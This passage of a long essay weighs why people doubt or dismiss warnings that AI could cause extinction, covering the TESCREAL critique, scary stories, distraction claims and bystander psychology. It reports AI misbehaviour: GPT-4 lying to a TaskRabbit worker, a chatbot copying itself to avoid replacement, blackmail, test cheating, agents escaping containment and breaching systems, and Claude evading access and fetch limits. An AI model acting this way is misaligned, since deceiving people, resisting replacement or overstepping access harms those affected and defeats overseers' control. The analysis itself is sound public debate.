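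Samuel had earlier described Silicon Valley's vision for AI as "religion, repackaged". In an extract that Christianity Today reprinted, she quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was also talking about enthusiasm rather than fear. He sometimes suspects that much of the excitement about artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) is "misplaced religious impulses".

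The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio compares going to a conference on AGI to attending a service for someone else's faith. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (October 2025), he says that the people he meets there are sincere and well-meaning, but that their evidence is flimsy and apparent improvements in AI are often tricks of presentation. Faith would be a natural explanation for their beliefs if he were right about the technology, but within a year of his writing this, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that make it.

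### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the fear comes from seven ideologies. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology, and extropians and cosmists also want minds very unlike ours to settle space. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

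Torres explains in the Truthdig conversation that the acronym began as a convenience, because they and Gebru were writing a paper about the influence of these ideas on AI and kept having to list several affiliations for one person. Nick Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, helped found longtermism and has close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists.

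A 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traces the desire to build AGI to the eugenics movement. The first wave of eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. From the 1970s, a second wave looked to genetic engineering and other new technologies that might change people directly. Torres says that first-wave eugenicists also developed transhumanism, by asking why they should stop at the best possible human being. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says in its summary *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement uses the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

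The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) connects this account with the religious explanation. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Gebru and Torres to argue that the humanity AI safety promises to save doesn't really include Black people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think the ideology undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment work.

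The moral charge may well be right about particular people, and it matters for deciding who should have power over AI. The intellectual charge needs a separate argument, because an idea can be sound even if the person who introduced it had objectionable politics. Galton, for example, also introduced correlation in statistics, which people who despise his politics still use.

Torres gives the best reason to doubt that the ideology would produce the fear anyway. Torres says the movement contains both "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want to build it faster. The two groups share much the same vision of the future but disagree about the probability of disaster. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres sees both groups as part of one futuristic faith, but a shared faith can't explain why only one group is afraid.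 Yudkowsky once wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence. He still hopes that humanity will colonise the galaxies, as Samuel reports, and he now puts the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent. Torres describes Ben Goertzel, who traced Jacob Coxon's alarm to effective altruism, as the leading modern cosmist.

People can also have the fear without the ideology. In the Asterisk essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan points out that it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism and extropianism. Torres may be an even better example, as a former longtermist who came to think the ideology deeply harmful but still supports a moratorium on AI research. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that if advanced technologies keep developing at the present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter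 of when rather than if".

Brennan thinks the concept gets something right, because an outsider in Silicon Valley may notice assumptions that the locals no longer see. In the same way, a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they agree on, such as choosing leaders by vote. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards delaying AI as deadly, both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will soon make the world very strange. If people hold these assumptions only because everyone they know does, their belief that superintelligence is coming is open to debunking. But Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about what a superintelligence would do to us, so their views on that need a different explanation.

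Longtermism could in principle lead people to campaign against AI almost regardless of the evidence. Gebru remembers someone telling her, more than ten years before the Truthdig event, that even a minuscule chance of AI wiping us out outweighs everything else, because so many people might live in the future. But Brennan says no significant number of people have reshaped their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Those who worry about AI generally think the danger is large and near. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent would alarm even someone who cared only about their own family.

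Brennan therefore thinks the dispute is about facts, and that someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. One might reply on Torres's behalf that this goes slightly too far, because philosophy can affect which facts a person finds easy to accept. But if an advocate gives reasons for a 10 percent risk, critics can examine the claim without knowing what he thinks about colonising space.

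### Stories and the captcha test

Lewis attributes the fear partly to films made after 1945, such as *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, from which audiences learned that uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk. He thinks people now apply that lesson to AI. He adds that events such as the financial crisis of 2008 destroyed people's confidence that democratic societies can manage change. Salvaggio similarly thinks the warning persuades lawmakers and journalists because it confirms beliefs they formed from decades of science fiction.

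The debunking argument does undermine some people's fear of AI. Stories about murderous robots were written long before any machine could do what they describe, so their writers weren't reporting on real machines. Someone whose only reason to fear AI is *The Terminator* would fear it whether or not it was dangerous. But many people who fear AI have other reasons, which do bear on whether it is dangerous.

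Lewis's own examples also show that a frightening film can be about a real danger. He says nuclear weapons are the only technology that has ever posed an existential risk, so a person who learned to fear them from *Dr. Strangelove* was right to be afraid. His list of false alarms includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. The prediction was too high, by Lewis's figures, but anyone who had dismissed it as another disaster film would have been badly prepared for 2020.

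Stories do more obvious damage when people retell experiments. The best example is a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which the model got past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on American television in 2024. In his version, GPT-4 couldn't solve the puzzle, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. One of the programme's hosts called this terrifying.

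*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published by Quanta Magazine in April 2026, compares Harari's version with the transcripts. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, ran the test, and its own record shows that its prompt told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account for it with a captcha-solving service. The prompt also said that GPT-4 already had a TaskRabbit account. The testers gave it the name Mary Brown and a payment card, which thinkingaides, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, says was a debit card with $250 on it. They operated the TaskRabbit site for it, and when it lost track of the job, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas.

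So GPT-4 did not come up with the plan of hiring someone. Harari hadn't invented his version, though, which closely follows the one in OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's training and faults. OpenAI had left out the prompts and the human help. Quanta suspects that the company liked the publicity, which would make Harari's retelling a case of criti-hype. (Quanta had to correct its own account of how the testers guided the model.)

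Even in the corrected account, GPT-4 lied to the worker. According to Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Quanta answers that a chatbot produces plausible text, and poor eyesight is a plausible reason for someone called Mary Brown to need help with a captcha. That may explain the lie, but the worker was still deceived. The test is weak evidence that an AI will scheme on its own initiative, but somewhat better evidence that one will deceive a person to finish a job.

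Quanta found a similar gap in a story Geoffrey Hinton told at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. Hinton said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers meant to replace it, and that it really didn't want them to shut it down. Transcripts from the testing group Apollo Research show that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had then shown it an email saying that the company was abandoning this goal, with an explanation of how it might copy itself. When Quanta asked about this, Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic system card.

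He also fell back on a familiar argument that doesn't depend on the story, which is that an intelligent agent has to survive to achieve whatever goals we give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people asked for a cup of coffee don't start accumulating all the resources in the world and making sure nobody can stop them. Quanta's other expert, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, holds that only something like a living body, which falls apart unless it maintains itself, could really care about surviving.

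Mitchell's reply addresses Hinton's reasoning, and it may be right. Di Paolo's point is less damaging, because a chess program defends its king without caring about anything. Quanta concludes that there is no reason to fear that AIs will trick or destroy us to avoid being switched off, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." That is a large exception, since people constantly tell AI systems to pursue goals. Mitchell also says that systems with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if they were only playing a role. If chatbots do improvise from their training text, the many stories in it about treacherous machines might make treachery more likely.

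### Machines that behave like companies

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that technologists who fear AI have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He takes up Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up destroying civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, Chiang says, but technologists take it seriously because they already know technology companies, which pursue one goal without restraint, grow exponentially and crush their competitors.

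Chiang considers the fears "probably genuine" rather than a trick. He notes that Mark Zuckerberg is complacent about AI, even though an apparent threat from it would be a useful distraction for him. But Chiang denies that the fears reflect a real threat, and attributes them to technologists' inability to think of moderation as a virtue.

Zuckerberg doesn't fit this explanation either. If running a ruthless company made people fear ruthless machines, he should be afraid, because his company's motto was "Move fast and break things". People who never ran such a company have also had the fear. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago. He adds that Stephen Hawking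 endorsed it before the tycoons did.

Alexander also objects to diagnosing projection from a resemblance, because anyone can find resemblances anywhere. By the same reasoning, he argues, one could say that physicists invented black holes in the image of Einstein, a superstar whose fame drew money away from the humanities. As a psychiatrist, he has seen amateur therapists decide that a patient who says her husband hates their children must be the one who hates them, and sometimes the husband turns out to be abusing the children.

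The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) also objects to Chiang's logic. He summarises Chiang as saying that capitalism and superintelligence are alike, but only capitalism exists today, so only capitalism is dangerous. He calls the conclusion a non sequitur. Some of Alexander's readers thought this objection missed the point because Chiang's real subject was capitalism. That is a fair defence of the essay, but people still use the comparison against the warning. For example, Mitchell cited it to Quanta in 2026 as the model for people's "AI fantasies".

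Chiang's one argument about AI itself is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that we could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time proving incomprehensible theorems. One of Alexander's readers answered that a powerful enough mathematician might want the atoms in your body to build itself a bigger brain. Whether it would want them depends on how such systems come to have goals, which we can't learn by studying Silicon Valley's character.

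The resemblance between companies and superintelligences may even support the warning. Alexander thinks it is real, because each optimises for something other than human welfare. He writes that Facebook's staff know people value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Chiang similarly says that the people in charge of corporations are capable of insight, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. If a company made up of human beings can understand what people value and still disregard it, a machine might too.

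## The view that the danger is unproven or matters less than present harms

A critic can reject the extinction warning without any theory about the people who give it, by arguing that nobody has shown the danger to be real, or that other harms should come first even if it might be real. For example, the philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek power. It concludes that the case for worrying about extinction needs to be developed further to match the interest governments have taken in it. Gary Marcus took the same approach in his reply to Jacob Coxon, defending Coxon but disputing his claim.

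Most such criticism appears in newspapers, blogs and social media posts, where few writers spell out their premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three popular arguments: that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today, that the real danger is human frailty, and that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it can still intervene. The paper finds that none gives a compelling reason to dismiss the risk of extinction. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter of 2023. Readers may discount the findings for that, but the premises are explicit enough for them to check themselves.

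Their list leaves out the complaint that nobody can test the warning at all.

### Whether anyone can test the warning

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unfalsifiable for practical purposes. It only makes predictions about machines nobody has built, so no observation available now could count against it. The founders want a theory that also predicts something about weaker AI, so that people can check it now. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual murderous superintelligence as evidence.

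Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is very weak evidence about what it would do with more power, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply by comparing the chatbot to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody would believe that without a specific reason. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that chatbots are secretly hostile, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the coworker wasn't trained to bring cookies.

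The book's online supplement does offer some evidence. It lists cases of AI misbehaviour, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what one would expect if training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is distinctly human behaviour, since Hitler, for example, was a person. They have a point about the word "alien", but a theory of "human drives" is no easier to falsify, because almost any behaviour has some human precedent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, adds that the drives needn't be alien to be dangerous, as even one selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be a danger.

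Another commenter gives the advocates' usual answer about testing, which is that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until an AI is very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Advocates are right that an argument about a future machine can be sound before the machine exists. But an advocate who treats a scheming chatbot as support for the warning must also treat each of the many cooperative ones as at least slight evidence against it.

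Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to spend a long time at middling levels of power, like Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. They expect engineers to see problems and fix them during that time, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the fixes will eventually have to work on the first try, against an AI strong enough to win. Observers can learn something about who is right by watching whether control over AI improves as quickly as AI does.

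The academic literature doesn't settle the matter. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, some of them about machines becoming conscious or aware of their own mortality. They argue that such futures can't be proven or disproven, only judged more or less plausible, and they would prefer research on how AI is already embedded in society. But their search ended in September 2024 and excluded the books and blogs where much of this argument takes place.

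People still have to decide what to do about a danger that nobody can prove or disprove. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure no more than once in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

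Hardly anyone could claim to know that the risk is that low. One sceptic in the forum discussion puts the chance that a single human or AI agent will have more power than all the others combined within ten years at below 0.001 percent, and calls this a guess. Even that ceiling is a hundred times Price's limit. So the rule makes a good case for studying the danger, but it is less help in deciding what to give up to avoid it, because a rule that always put tiny probabilities of disaster first would forbid almost anything. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Barnett and colleagues think claims of that kind have almost no evidence behind them.

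### What AI agents did in 2026

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely, if ever, caught AIs plotting to kill everyone. That is still true. But critics who say there is no evidence of danger at all now have to address what the companies have disclosed about their own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) lists breaches at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal, another technology company. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and identified four patterns behind it: cheating to get a high score, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on one another's goals.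 Later that month Anthropic revealed that Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

In September, ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reported at least six more cases from OpenAI. In October, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) described others involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

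Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

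These cases support one premise of the extinction warning, that a capable system may pursue a task in ways its makers never intended. They also show that companies have failed to contain their agents and sometimes didn't notice. They are much weaker evidence that AI will try to seize power, since cheating on a test or shortening a link is very different from that. None of them shows how losing control of an AI would lead to everyone's death, which Marcus says no advocate has explained.

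Anthropic's assessments of its own models are similar. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had seen its most capable model take misaligned actions to complete its work, but did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals". Evan Hubinger, an internal reviewer of the 2025 report, fears later AI that improves itself.

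AI companies give differing accounts of how near such AI is. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International.

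Anthropic's figure and Google DeepMind's could both be right, because an AI can do a lot of a laboratory's work without making the laboratory much faster, for instance if everyone is still waiting for computing power. Together, the figures suggest that the process that advocates fear has begun in some form. They don't show whether it will run out of control, and steady progress with a lot of human direction is roughly what Barnett and colleagues would have predicted.

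### Human frailty and the off switch

The argument from human frailty starts from the fact that careless, greedy or malicious people can do terrible things with AI that is nowhere near superintelligent. Swoboda and colleagues set it out roughly like this:

1. AI threatens humanity's existence only where human frailty plays a part.
2. So we can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties.
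3. We have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Anthropic's July incident fits this argument fairly well. Axios reported that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and checking for that doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. But the same mistake with a chatbot from 2020 would probably have done no harm, so the AI's abilities mattered as well as human carelessness.

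Swoboda and colleagues object mainly to the conclusion. People can work on both problems, and they may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. The first premise also risks becoming empty. If a defender counts handing research over to AI agents as frailty, along with combining several teams' discoveries without thinking about the result, then every technological disaster is due to frailty and we learn nothing about AI from the premise. People may also be too frail to fix their frailties. For example, Geoffrey Hinton and the AI scientist Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one set of leading experts must be badly wrong.

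The checkpoints argument is more hopeful about people. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, someone would have to build it. People would also have to give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and lose the ability to shut it down. Each of these is an opportunity to intervene, so people can prevent the catastrophe by choosing well. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI driving them to extinction and turn the computers off. (He has since come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.)

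Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail, because a superintelligence could make money on the financial markets, hack its way to weapons that nobody had given it and hide copies of itself. But they define superintelligence as an intellect far beyond ours in virtually every domain, so it would win any contest by definition. Their argument therefore doesn't answer critics who expect a long period of AI that is powerful but beatable.

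The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they involve AI that exists. OpenAI's agents got into systems no one had given them access to, and the company took months to discover two critical cases, which Schmidt's question would not lead one to expect. But people did eventually find out, and nothing in these reports suggests that the agents could have resisted a shutdown.

Swoboda and colleagues have only slightly more confidence in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, which is hard when new abilities appear unpredictably, and then agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were still asking for the tools that would make a slowdown possible, so they evidently don't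 think this checkpoint works.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics care less about whether the danger is real than about the present harms people neglect while discussing it. A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today", such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. Even if talk of catastrophe does draw attention away from these harms, the warning could still be true.

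According to the distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, talk of extinction brings hype and investment to the industry, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. A further premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now.

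Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of the argument that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms. They think ChatGPT explains the investment in AI more simply than the warnings do. Executives dominate policy debates in other industries too, and those in tobacco and energy typically did so by playing down risks. Politicians have also continued to address present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risk, while President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

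Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. One group read five about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

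The headlines about existential risk changed the ratings as follows. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
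| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Only the drop of 0.42 in May looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

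A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, takes this to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas legislators have limited time for hearings and editors have limited space on the front page. Participants also read only five headlines and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully argues that the finding counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

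At least in the news, existential risks have received much less attention than societal and legal ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the harms in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 percent of the articles reported societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 33 percent reported legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7 percent reported existential risks, and 2 percent, the smallest share, reported environmental harm. GPT-4o made a fair number of mistakes. The sample also ends almost two years before Coxon's thread, so the proportions may be different now.

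Policymakers in the American states seem even less distracted from present harms. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed reports from the 18 state AI committees that had published any. None of the reports mentioned the risk of AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, although 48 percent of the research literature used for comparison did. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61 percent of the reports. The warning of extinction has received more attention at higher levels of government. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about "risk of extinction" to the European Parliament in 2023.

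The critics' case looks strongest on funding. According to Manifund, a major funder of AI safety says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field. The European AI & Society Fund announced a far smaller sum in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, for groups working on issues such as surveillance, discrimination and data centres.

But a gap in funding doesn't show that funding for one cause reduced funding for the other. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was already in the news. The big safety funder donates its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so if its spending on AI has displaced anything, it may well be malaria prevention.

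The US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 suggest a different source of distraction, which is enthusiasm about AI's benefits. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the testimony of sixteen witnesses, ten of whom represented industry. They made broad claims about what AI might do for people one day, and senators often repeated these claims without the qualifications, as though they were proven. The study concludes that this enthusiasm sidelined harms such as automated scams against older Americans. It is one researcher's reading of a single set of hearings, but if it is right, the promise of AI's benefits distracts senators from present harms more than talk of extinction does.

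## The view that people resist the warning for psychological reasons

Many advocates think people resist the extinction warning because it sounds absurd, nobody nearby looks alarmed, the remedies are unwelcome and it is frightening, rather than because the critics' arguments persuade them. They think people then need another explanation for why someone would give such a warning, and the easiest one to find is the speaker's motives. Psychologists have studied most of these tendencies, but usually in experiments about smoke, blood donation or married life, so applying the findings to AI is often a guess.

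Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). The chapter draws on research into heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a decent answer quickly but go wrong in predictable ways. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experiments on the psychology of existential risk existed yet.

### Why the warning sounds absurd

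The "absurdity heuristic" is Yudkowsky's name for judging a claim false because it sounds ridiculous. It usually works well, since nobody needs to investigate a report that a brick fell upwards. But helium balloons do rise, and someone who knows the physics should trust the calculation over how absurd the result seems. Scott Alexander describes a worse failure in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, where he imagines a man who hears about evolution and is so sure that monkeys can't turn into humans that he stops thinking about it.

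Yudkowsky thinks the shortcut of dismissing whatever sounds absurd works worst for future technology, because the world changes so much every fifty years. He argues that people who called forecasts absurd over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". That seems too strong, because he considers the absurd-sounding things that happened and leaves out the absurd-sounding forecasts that failed. A fair test would take all the forecasts from 1900 that sounded absurd at the time and count how many came true.

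Still, "absurd" is a risky word to use about the future. Suppose a person calls something absurd whenever he thinks it has a 1 percent chance of happening, and one in ten of those things then happens. He will have underestimated the danger tenfold, even though he was right nine times out of ten.

The absurdity heuristic is Yudkowsky's suggestion rather than a laboratory finding. The most similar well-studied heuristic is representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one expects. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had worried about social justice as a student. Of 88 undergraduates, 89 percent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many researchers have repeated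 the result, though fewer people make the mistake when asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description.

By the same shortcut, a listener may judge that AI won't kill everyone because the idea resembles a film and nothing in his own life. This is plausible conjecture. The Linda experiment also reveals a problem for advocates responding to Gary Marcus, who wants someone to explain how the last human would die. A detailed story will make the danger seem more likely, although each added detail makes that story less likely. Refusing to give details avoids this error but leaves Marcus without an answer.

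People also judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability. Yudkowsky cites research on people who live on flood plains and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so he expects people to underestimate the chance of one. But availability can also make people overestimate a risk. In studies from the 1970s that he also cites, Americans overestimated rare causes of death, and their errors closely matched how often newspapers reported each cause. The attention Jacob Coxon's thread received could be making people overestimate the danger from AI in the same way.

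Yudkowsky reports, from personal observations he labels as anecdotal, that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris could calmly discuss the end of humanity, and that some even wondered whether the species deserved to survive. He thinks they place extinction in a "separate magisterium" of myths and novels, and judge it as they would a story.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people saw a bigger difference between peace and the first catastrophe than between the two catastrophes, though fewer did when the researchers drew attention to the long-term future. So people may not see extinction as uniquely terrible, but they did think it would be very bad. The study was about how much extinction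 matters, so it doesn't explain why someone thinks AI is unlikely to cause it.

### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups (38 percent). When a student sat with two actors who had agreed to ignore the smoke, only 10 percent reported it, even as the room became hazy.

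The figure for groups of three is more surprising than it looks, because if each student had behaved as students did alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of the groups. The chance of all three staying put would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2 percent.

Most of the students who stayed said afterwards that they hadn't thought the smoke came from a fire. Some took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two thought it was a "truth gas" that the experimenters had let in to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. These two explained the smoke by what somebody might gain from it, much as people explain a warning about AI by what a company might gain.

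Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. He thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone leave without embarrassment. He argues that no event will do this for AI, so people who are waiting for one will wait until it is too late. He also thinks people mistake their worry about what others will think of them for uncertainty about whether there is a fire.

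Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, disputes most of this. Grace (2021) points out that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people see that others look calm and so fail to interpret the smoke as dangerous. The difference matters for AI because an embarrassed person is privately worried and would presumably admit it in an anonymous survey, while someone reassured by other people's calm would have no worry to report.

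Grace also doubts that fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky says. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors didn't leave even though an alarm was ringing. She also mentions the 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay the bill, but she is unsure how good the evidence is that this explains the deaths.

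In her view, embarrassment slows a society's response to danger without stopping it. As evidence builds up, a few people speak out and put up with looking silly, which makes speaking out easier for everyone else. *Beyond fire alarms*, a LessWrong summary of her case, notes that people became cautious about the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons without any single moment at which worrying became acceptable.

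The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July, and Coxon's resignation in September became a worldwide story, so nobody could still think that everyone was calm about AI. Many people responded by asking who had paid those raising the alarm. Embarrassment can't easily explain that suspicion, though it may explain some of the silence in earlier years.

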